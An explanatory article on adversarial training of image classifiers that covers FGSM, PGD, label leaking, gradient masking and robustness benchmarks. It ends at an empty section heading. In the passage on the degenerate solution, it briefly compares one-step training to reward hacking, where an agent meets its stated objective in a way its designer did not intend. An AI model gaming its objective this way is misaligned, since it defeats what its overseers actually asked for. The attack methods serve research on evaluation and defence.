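# Adversarial training for image classifiers: FGSM, PGD and early stopping

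## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more resistant to small changes chosen to mislead them. During training, an attack alters each image so that the classifier does badly on it, and the classifier then learns from the altered image with its correct label. Most of the method's history involves two attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps, became the standard from 2017, although training with it requires several times as much computation. In 2020 researchers found that one-step training can come close to PGD training in robustness, and that stopping early gives a more robust classifier than training to the end. Both findings depend on how robustness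 is measured, and the usual measurement can overestimate it but not underestimate it.

### What the attacker exploits

An image classifier takes an image, as a long list of pixel values, and returns a class. A neural network does this by computing a score (a logit) for each class, converting the scores into probabilities and picking the most probable class. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The loss measures how wrong the network is on one image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

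Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values, and tiny changes to all of them, each in the direction that raises the loss, can add up to a large change in the output.

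Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that slight changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They named inputs deliberately altered in this way adversarial examples. For an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier assign the image to $l$ while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for class $l$, and searched over the weighting until the classifier's output changed to $l$. The method worked for every image and network they tried. Photographs that the ImageNet classifier AlexNet had recognised correctly were all classified as "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness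 levels.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than changes chosen to fool the network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while chosen changes of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. The chosen changes also carried over between networks, so the weakness is not specific to one training run. Examples that Szegedy and colleagues built against one small network caused a 20.3% error rate on another with a different layout, while random noise more than four times as large caused only 5% on that second network.

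### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a photo of a cat with one of a dog, so every claim of robustness needs a perturbation budget, written ε, and a norm to measure the change. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the attacker has to keep $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales this to run from 0 to 1, so budgets are often written as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the values at once, raising some and lowering others.

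The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one value can be offset by smaller changes to others. On a 32 by 32 colour image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to move by half its range, or all 3,072 values to move by about 2.3 levels each. Moving all of them by the full 8 levels gives a length of 1.74, which is far over that budget. Robustness under one norm is therefore a different property from robustness under the other.

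The conventional perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 colour images in 10 or 100 classes) are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. MNIST's is 0.3 in ℓ∞, or 76 levels, which is large, but the digits remain legible because they are nearly pure black and white. Budgets also have a ceiling, since an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

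All of this assumes that a change within the budget doesn't alter the image's true class. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a classifier that fails this well-defined test will almost certainly fail realistic ones too. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a classifier will pass realistic ones. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On these images, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance, while the majority choice of other people matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

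### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$ drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $L$ for the loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that maximizes the loss. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. FGSM and PGD both solve the inner problem approximately, and much of the argument about adversarial training is over how good that approximation has to be.

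The worst-case loss has to be approximated because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and finding the highest is intractable in general. For norm budgets, it is NP-hard even with a single-layer network, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*. An attack finds a harmful change, though perhaps not the worst one, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the maximum. A proof technique can instead give an upper bound by overestimating what any change within the budget could do.

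### Empirical and certified defences

The two bounds correspond to two kinds of defence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes empirical defences as those that seem robust to known attacks, and certified defences as those that are provably robust. It calls adversarial training the most successful empirical defence. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) explains that one counterexample within the budget refutes a certificate but not an empirical claim. A claim of "50% robust accuracy", for example, already allows for half the images to be misclassified under attack.

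Interval bound propagation is one simple way to certify a prediction. It feeds the network a range for each pixel instead of a single value, then computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain every possible result. If the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the budget can alter the prediction. However, the ranges widen as they pass through the layers, and in a network not trained for certification they soon become too wide to prove anything.

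Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared adversarial training with training for certification on the same seven-layer network, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained version classified 73.55% of unmodified images correctly and 41.99% under a strong attack, and its certified accuracy was about zero. The version trained for certification scored 53.69%, 36.69% and 35.84% on the same measures. The verifier failed to settle any of the first ten images for the adversarially trained network within 1,000 seconds each, so its near-zero certified accuracy is not evidence that it lacks robustness. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and 42%. The range for the second network is less than one point wide, but its accuracy on unmodified images is 20 points lower.

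The lower bound on robust accuracy from proofs sometimes equals the upper bound from attacks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports such a case for a small CIFAR-10 network trained for certification. At a budget of 2/255, proofs cover 39.5% of 200 test images and PGD also fails on 39.5%, so robust accuracy on those 200 images is exactly 39.5%. Carlini and colleagues stress that a certificate covers only the images that have been checked.

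### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share it gets right under every change within the budget. Researchers can't try every change, so they run an attack and measure the share of images the classifier still gets right. The attack may miss changes that would cause errors, so this measurement is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can greatly overstate it.

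Mądry and colleagues showed how the figure moves on one MNIST network at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

More PGD steps let the attack get closer to a nearby local maximum of the loss. A restart begins from another random point within the allowed perturbation range and may reach a different maximum, which helps because the attacker needs only one success per image. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

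Running PGD for more steps does not guarantee a reliable measure of robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few iterations, and that its usual loss can fail when a classifier's scores are large. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD cannot tell which way to change the image. This is a case of gradient masking: harmful changes still exist, but the input gradients no longer point to them. Against a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, the classifier still labelled 79.67% of images correctly under an improved PGD with the usual loss, but only 40.22% under a mixed set of attacks.

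### AutoAttack and RobustBench

That mixed set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without any tuning. Two of its four parts are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting at twice the budget and halving it whenever progress slows. The first uses cross-entropy. The second aims at particular wrong classes with a variant of a new loss:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

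where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A constant that multiplies every score cancels out of the fraction, which closes the blind spot. The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients altogether and searches at random, so masking does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

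Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Robust accuracy fell far less for PGD-trained models, such as the one from Mądry and colleagues, which went from 47.04% to 44.04%.

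RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets and perturbation budgets, assumes an attacker who knows the whole network, and reports both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying, because defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier more robust. It also raises a warning if AutoAttack's random search finds noticeably more failures than its gradient attacks did, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. One such model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% after thirty restarts of the random search. AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, though a much tighter one than most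 papers had obtained with their own evaluations.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard's four norm-budget tracks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture.

Robust accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the attack, the perturbation budget and the test images are the same, and a score under one attack can't be converted into a score under another. In Croce and Hein's results, a 2019 defence by Zhang and Wang has higher accuracy than one by Carmon and colleagues under the cross-entropy attack alone (64.4% to 61.7%), but much lower accuracy under the full set of attacks (36.6% to 59.5%). Among the adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used,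 switching from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered one network's accuracy by 4.3 points and another's by 1.6. Scores can also differ between papers that use the same attack with different settings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs AutoAttack without FAB, with 40 steps instead of 100 and on a quarter of the test images, and its scores are about half a point above the leaderboard's.

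Robust accuracy also depends on the network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the seven-layer network of Melis and colleagues scores 41.99% and the much wider one of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. Both were trained on PGD examples, so a gap of two points between papers may not mean that one has a better training method.

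## Training on one-step attacks, 2014 to 2017

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples throughout, because every update changes the weights of the network being attacked. The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 was too slow for this. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* replaced it in 2014 with FGSM, which needs only one gradient computation per image. Networks trained on FGSM examples became much more resistant to FGSM, but by 2017 researchers had found that many of them had hardly any resistance to stronger attacks.

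### Deriving FGSM

Suppose that the loss behaves like a straight-line function of the image within the perturbation budget. If $g$ is the input gradient, the loss after a change δ is then approximately

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Every pixel value has its own term in the sum, and an ℓ∞ budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the pixel value by ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by ε. This gives the whole attack:

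$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If the approximation holds, the loss rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The actual rise can be much smaller if the gradient changes direction a short way from the image, and a full step of size ε may end where the loss is no higher than at the start.

### Why many tiny changes add up

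The 2014 paper also used linearity to explain why adversarial examples exist. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $w \cdot x$, called its activation. Changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the mean absolute size of the weights. The budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total effect grows with $n$.

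A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. With ε = 8/255 and a mean weight size of 0.05, the activation grows by 0.0314 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. In a two-class classifier, this can cut the probability of the correct class from 92% to 8%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.05, raising or lowering each input by 8 levels at random typically changes the activation by only about 0.09.

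"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, since their designers choose nearly linear units that are easy to train. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks or overfitting. The paper's main evidence was the success of FGSM, which at ε = 0.25 on MNIST reduced the accuracy of a simple linear classifier to 0.1% and that of a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise-linear units) to 10.6%. The maxout network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

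Linearity could also explain why one network's adversarial examples fool another, if both have learned roughly the same weights. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified an example, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because it responds strongly only near particular points. This supports the linear explanation but doesn't prove that it covers every case.

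Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected one part of the argument. A unit with more inputs usually starts with smaller weights, whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs. The growth in activation is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so it doubles, rather than quadruples, when an image has four times as many pixel values. They proved that vulnerability grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for most common network designs before training. In their experiments, this growth persisted after both ordinary and PGD training but faded under strong regularisation (extra constraints on what the network may learn).

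### Logistic regression, where FGSM is exact

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst-case perturbation. The classifier computes the score $w \cdot x + b$. If the label $y$ is 1 or −1, the loss is $\zeta(-y(w \cdot x + b))$, where $\zeta(z) = \log(1+e^z)$. The loss is small when the score is far from zero and has the same sign as the label.

The input gradient is a positive multiple of $-y\,w$, so FGSM chooses $\delta = -\varepsilon\, y \operatorname{sign}(w)$. This lowers $y(w \cdot x + b)$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the worst case therefore means minimising

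$$\mathbb{E}\;\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

(The formula printed in the paper puts $y$ in front of the whole bracket, which gives the penalty the wrong sign when $y = -1$.) No other change within the budget raises the loss more, because the score is linear in the image and the loss always rises as the score moves away from the label. On a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM at ε = 0.25 reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 1%.

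The new term resembles ℓ1 weight decay, a standard method that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss to keep weights small. But the new term is inside ζ, so it almost disappears for images that the classifier gets right by a wide margin. Suppose $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is 4.8. An image with $y(w \cdot x + b) = 2$ has a loss of 0.13 before the attack and 2.86 after it, while an image with a value of 10 has a loss of about 0.006 after the attack. Weight decay adds the same penalty in both cases. On MNIST, adversarial training of maxout networks worked well at ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its own training images.

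### Training deep networks on FGSM examples

A linear classifier can't be insensitive to small changes near every training image and still separate the classes. A deep network can, at least in principle, but ordinary training gives it no reason to. The 2014 paper therefore trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta,x,y) = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

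with α = 0.5. The attack uses the current weights at every step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small ε, this is the same as adding $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ to the ordinary loss, which follows from putting the linear approximation into the second term. The equivalence lasts only as long as the loss stays nearly linear within the budget, and training can change that.

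On MNIST, adversarial training raised a maxout network's accuracy on FGSM examples from 10.6% to 82.1%. When the trained network made a mistake, it gave the wrong class an average probability of 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy on FGSM examples was 13.8% when the noise moved every pixel value up or down by ε, and 9.6% when the noise was uniform.

The main aim of adversarial training at the time was higher clean accuracy, which rose from 99.06% to 99.16%. A larger network then reached 99.22% on average over five runs, compared with 98.86% without adversarial training. Its clean validation error (the error on held-out images) had become almost flat, so the researchers chose the number of epochs (passes through the training data) using the error on adversarial versions of those images, which was still changing. They then retrained the network on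 all 60,000 images. This was a forerunner of the early stopping that became important in 2020, though its purpose here was to improve clean accuracy.

The robustness figures all came from FGSM. Examples made against the original network reduced the trained network's accuracy to 80.4%, slightly lower than the 82.1% under FGSM examples made against the trained network itself. This was a possible sign of a problem, because an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not.

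### Label leaking on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to Inception v3 on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial versions. A network trained at a single ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 brightness levels.

When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. They compared this with a one-step attack towards the class that the network considers least likely, which makes no use of the correct label:

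| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The network can learn to infer the label from that change. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. They re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to show up in its overall accuracy.

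They advised against testing with FGSM and other attacks that use the true label. For training, however, replacing the true label with the network's own prediction was not enough. In a shorter comparison, a network trained this way scored 40.9% under FGSM at ε = 8, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training and 76.2% with training on the least-likely-class attack.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that label leaking doesn't require true labels during training. They trained a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 on the least-likely-class attack, and it still classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% of clean images. Under a multi-step attack, its accuracy was 9.2% at ε = 4.

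They attribute this to curvature in the loss surface. In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at its FGSM version. The two gradients became slightly opposed after a change of 1 to 3 levels. Beyond that point, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a larger FGSM step can make the image easier to classify.

Label leaking is closely related to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of one-step training that researchers described in 2020. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) describes collapsed networks that can recognise label information in their own FGSM changes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapsed network that scored 76.62% under FGSM and zero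 under ten-step PGD.

### Iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues also tested their networks with an iterative version of FGSM:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + a\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

The attack starts from the original image and moves each pixel value by one level per step ($a = 1$). It recomputes the gradient after every step and clips each value to within ε of the original. At ε = 8 it takes ten steps. A second version of the attack moves step by step towards the least likely class. PGD works similarly to the first version but usually starts from a random point.

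Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training with the one-step least-likely-class attack protected a network against that attack but gave little or no protection against iterative ones. Accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 8 rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Under the iterative attack towards the least likely class, the trained network scored 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of an ordinary network. Under the iterative attack that uses the true label, it scored 23.5%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 26.4%. They also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit.

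They thought the poor transfer of iterative examples between networks gave some indirect protection. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network at ε = 16, 56% also fooled a second network with different starting weights, compared with 13% of those from the iterative least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore have to rely on one-step examples, which the trained network seemed to resist.

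### The degenerate solution

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking and described a way around defences that rely on it. The attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the target's outputs, creates adversarial examples for the substitute and uses them against the target. Against an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15, direct FGSM at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time, while examples transferred from a substitute succeeded 39% of the time. When the network was trained at ε = 0.3, both rates were about 1%, so FGSM training did not always cause masking.

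Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how one-step training can produce masking. Adversarial training aims for a low loss at the worst point within the budget, but one-step training measures the loss only at the point the attack produces. That loss can be small because the network is robust, so that no allowed change does much harm. It can also be small because the loss surface curves near each image, so that the gradient points to a harmless change while harmful ones remain. The paper calls this second outcome the degenerate solution. Both outcomes minimise the training objective, which does not favour robustness. Tramèr and colleagues compare the problem to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

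Their evidence came from the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the least-likely-class attack. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss reached by a strong iterative attack on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The directions of the two attacks were also less similar on the trained network, with an average cosine of 0.02 instead of 0.13. The trained network's gradients had grown in average length from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attack.

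One-step attacks made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. Examples made on an ordinary Inception v3 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v4 to 60.8%, while examples made on the adversarially trained version of Inception v3 reduced it only to 68.9%. Training had therefore changed the network's gradients so that they produced less harmful examples, rather than only teaching the network to recognise one kind of harmful example.

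The model was also more vulnerable to examples made against other models than to those made against itself. At ε = 16/256, its accuracy was 73.4% under the one-step attack on its own weights and 63.7% on examples made against Inception v4. The indirect protection that Kurakin and colleagues had hoped for was therefore weaker than it had seemed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, later listed this pattern among the warning signs of gradient masking, along with one-step attacks that beat iterative ones. They distinguish masking that a network learns in training from "obfuscated gradients", which are unusable because of how the defence is designed, for example because it includes steps that have no gradient. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, but PGD training did not.

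Label leaking alone can't explain the degenerate solution. In their MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues used the network's predicted class instead of the true label, and the ratio of one-step to iterative loss still fell from 17% to zero for one network design.

### A random step before the gradient step

If the loss surface is misleading only very close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues call this attack R+FGSM:

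$$x' = x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(r), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here $r$ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution, and α is now the length of the random step, which they set to ε/2. The attack spends half its budget on a random move and still needs only one gradient. They used the least-likely-class version on ImageNet:

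| Attack at ε = 16/256 | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| Random step, then one step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |

Two gradient steps were a stronger attack on the ordinary network than a random step followed by a gradient step. The opposite was true for the adversarially trained network, so a first step along its gradient at the original image was less effective than one in a random direction.

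An MNIST network trained on the stronger attack, R+FGSM, classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples. A different form of random start made one-step training far more successful in 2020.

Input dropout, which blanks out random parts of each image during training, helped in at least one case. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained with it scored 88.4% under FGSM and 88.9% under R+FGSM, while the same design without it scored 95.7% and 59.4%. The benefit was marginal for their other designs. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) later traced the masking to overfitting early in training and proposed a dropout schedule to prevent it.

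### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution is possible because the network being trained also determines the attack. Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates each batch's adversarial examples from either the current network or one of several other networks with fixed weights, chosen at random. The current network cannot influence the fixed networks' gradients, so it can lower its loss on their examples only by learning to classify them.

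To test this, they transferred 20 attacks from networks that had played no part in training. Inception v3's accuracy under the worst of these attacks rose from 59.2% with ordinary one-step training to 66.0% with two fixed networks, while its clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.4%. A larger network, Inception ResNet v2, improved from 65.5% to 73.0% and lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy. This larger network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defending networks. The gradients also became more useful. The ratio of the loss from one-step attacks to the loss from iterative attacks rose from 7% to 13% for Inception v3, and to 18% with a third fixed network.

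The method gave little protection against attackers who knew the weights. Under iterative attacks and the random-step attack, the ensemble-trained networks did about as badly as the network from Kurakin and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, Na and colleagues found that ensemble training raised accuracy under an iterative attack at ε = 4 from 9.2% to 21.1%. They reached 42.5% by adding iterative examples made against a fixed, adversarially trained network and penalizing differences between the new network's internal responses to clean and attacked images, but accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 fell from 95.2% to 69.1%.

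## Training on multi-step attacks, 2017

One-step training failed because a network could lower its training loss by weakening the attack instead of becoming robust. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on a stronger, iterative attack with ImageNet in 2016 and saw no benefit. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues showed that such training works on MNIST and CIFAR-10 if the network is large enough. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack at a budget of 8/255, while the same network trained on FGSM examples classified none correctly. Their method took about eight times as much computation as ordinary training and lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight percentage points.

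### The PGD algorithm

The PGD attack starts at a random point within the perturbation budget and then repeats two operations. It takes a gradient-sign step of size α, which is smaller than ε, and then moves any pixel value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This second operation is the projection, written Π:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

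Each entry of $u$ is a random number between −ε and ε. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is clipping. If a pixel value starts at 120 and the budget is 8 levels, a step that would take it to 129 stops at 128. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack usually steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the whole change whenever its length exceeds ε.

Training runs this attack on every batch and then updates the weights once:

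```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the image
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip δ to [−ε, ε], keeping x + δ a valid image
    θ ← θ − learning rate · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8 levels. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. The steps add up to more than the budget in both cases, so an attack that starts near the original image can reach the limit and still change direction. PGD training starts each attack from a random point and uses only attacked images, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had started from the original image and kept clean images in half of every batch. One random start per image is enough in each epoch, because the image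 gets a new one in the next.

### A one-dimensional example

Imagine an image with a single pixel value and a budget of 8. Suppose that changing the value by δ changes the loss by

$$\delta - \frac{\delta^2}{8}$$

The slope is $1 - \delta/4$, which is 1 at the original image. FGSM therefore uses its whole budget to move to δ = 8, where the change in loss is 8 − 64/8 = 0.

PGD with a step size of 2, also started from δ = 0, first moves to δ = 2, where the loss has risen by 1.5 and the slope is still positive. The next step takes it to δ = 4, where the loss has risen by 2 and is at its maximum. The slope there is zero, so the attack stops.

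PGD's result depends on its step size. With a step of 3, it moves to 3, then 6, then back to 3, so its gain alternates between 1.875 and 1.5 and never reaches 2. AutoAttack's versions of PGD halve their step size to avoid this problem.

If the change in loss were equal to δ, both attacks would end at δ = 8. FGSM would get there in one step. PGD would get there in four, and clipping would keep it there. PGD's extra steps help only if the loss is curved within the budget. A network trained on FGSM examples can learn such a curve, because its training includes the harmless point at δ = 8 but not the harmful one at δ = 4.

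### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Real images have thousands of pixel values, and the loss has many peaks within the budget, so PGD could easily stop at a low one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained networks had much lower losses.

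The runs found more than one peak. Their end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. The directions from the original image to the end points were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss surface therefore has many separate peaks of almost the same height.

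Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients, would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They compared this limited form of security to that of cryptography, which holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

The experiment shows that the starting point hardly affects the loss that PGD reaches. But all the runs use the same method, so they could all fall short in the same way. There could also be much higher peaks that PGD rarely or never reaches from a random start, as the experiment's designers acknowledged. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) provides evidence of such peaks. Its "interval attack" computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over whole regions, uses them to choose a promising region, and runs PGD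 from there. The attack found much larger losses than PGD did from 100,000 random starts.

Croce and Hein also found a shortfall when they ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from 2017. At all seven fixed step sizes they tried, the loss levelled off below what their adaptive version reached. The effect on accuracy was modest. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version with the usual loss and 54.00% under the adaptive one. The conjecture was too strong as a claim about the highest possible loss, but PGD is usually a good approximation for networks without gradient masking.

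### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

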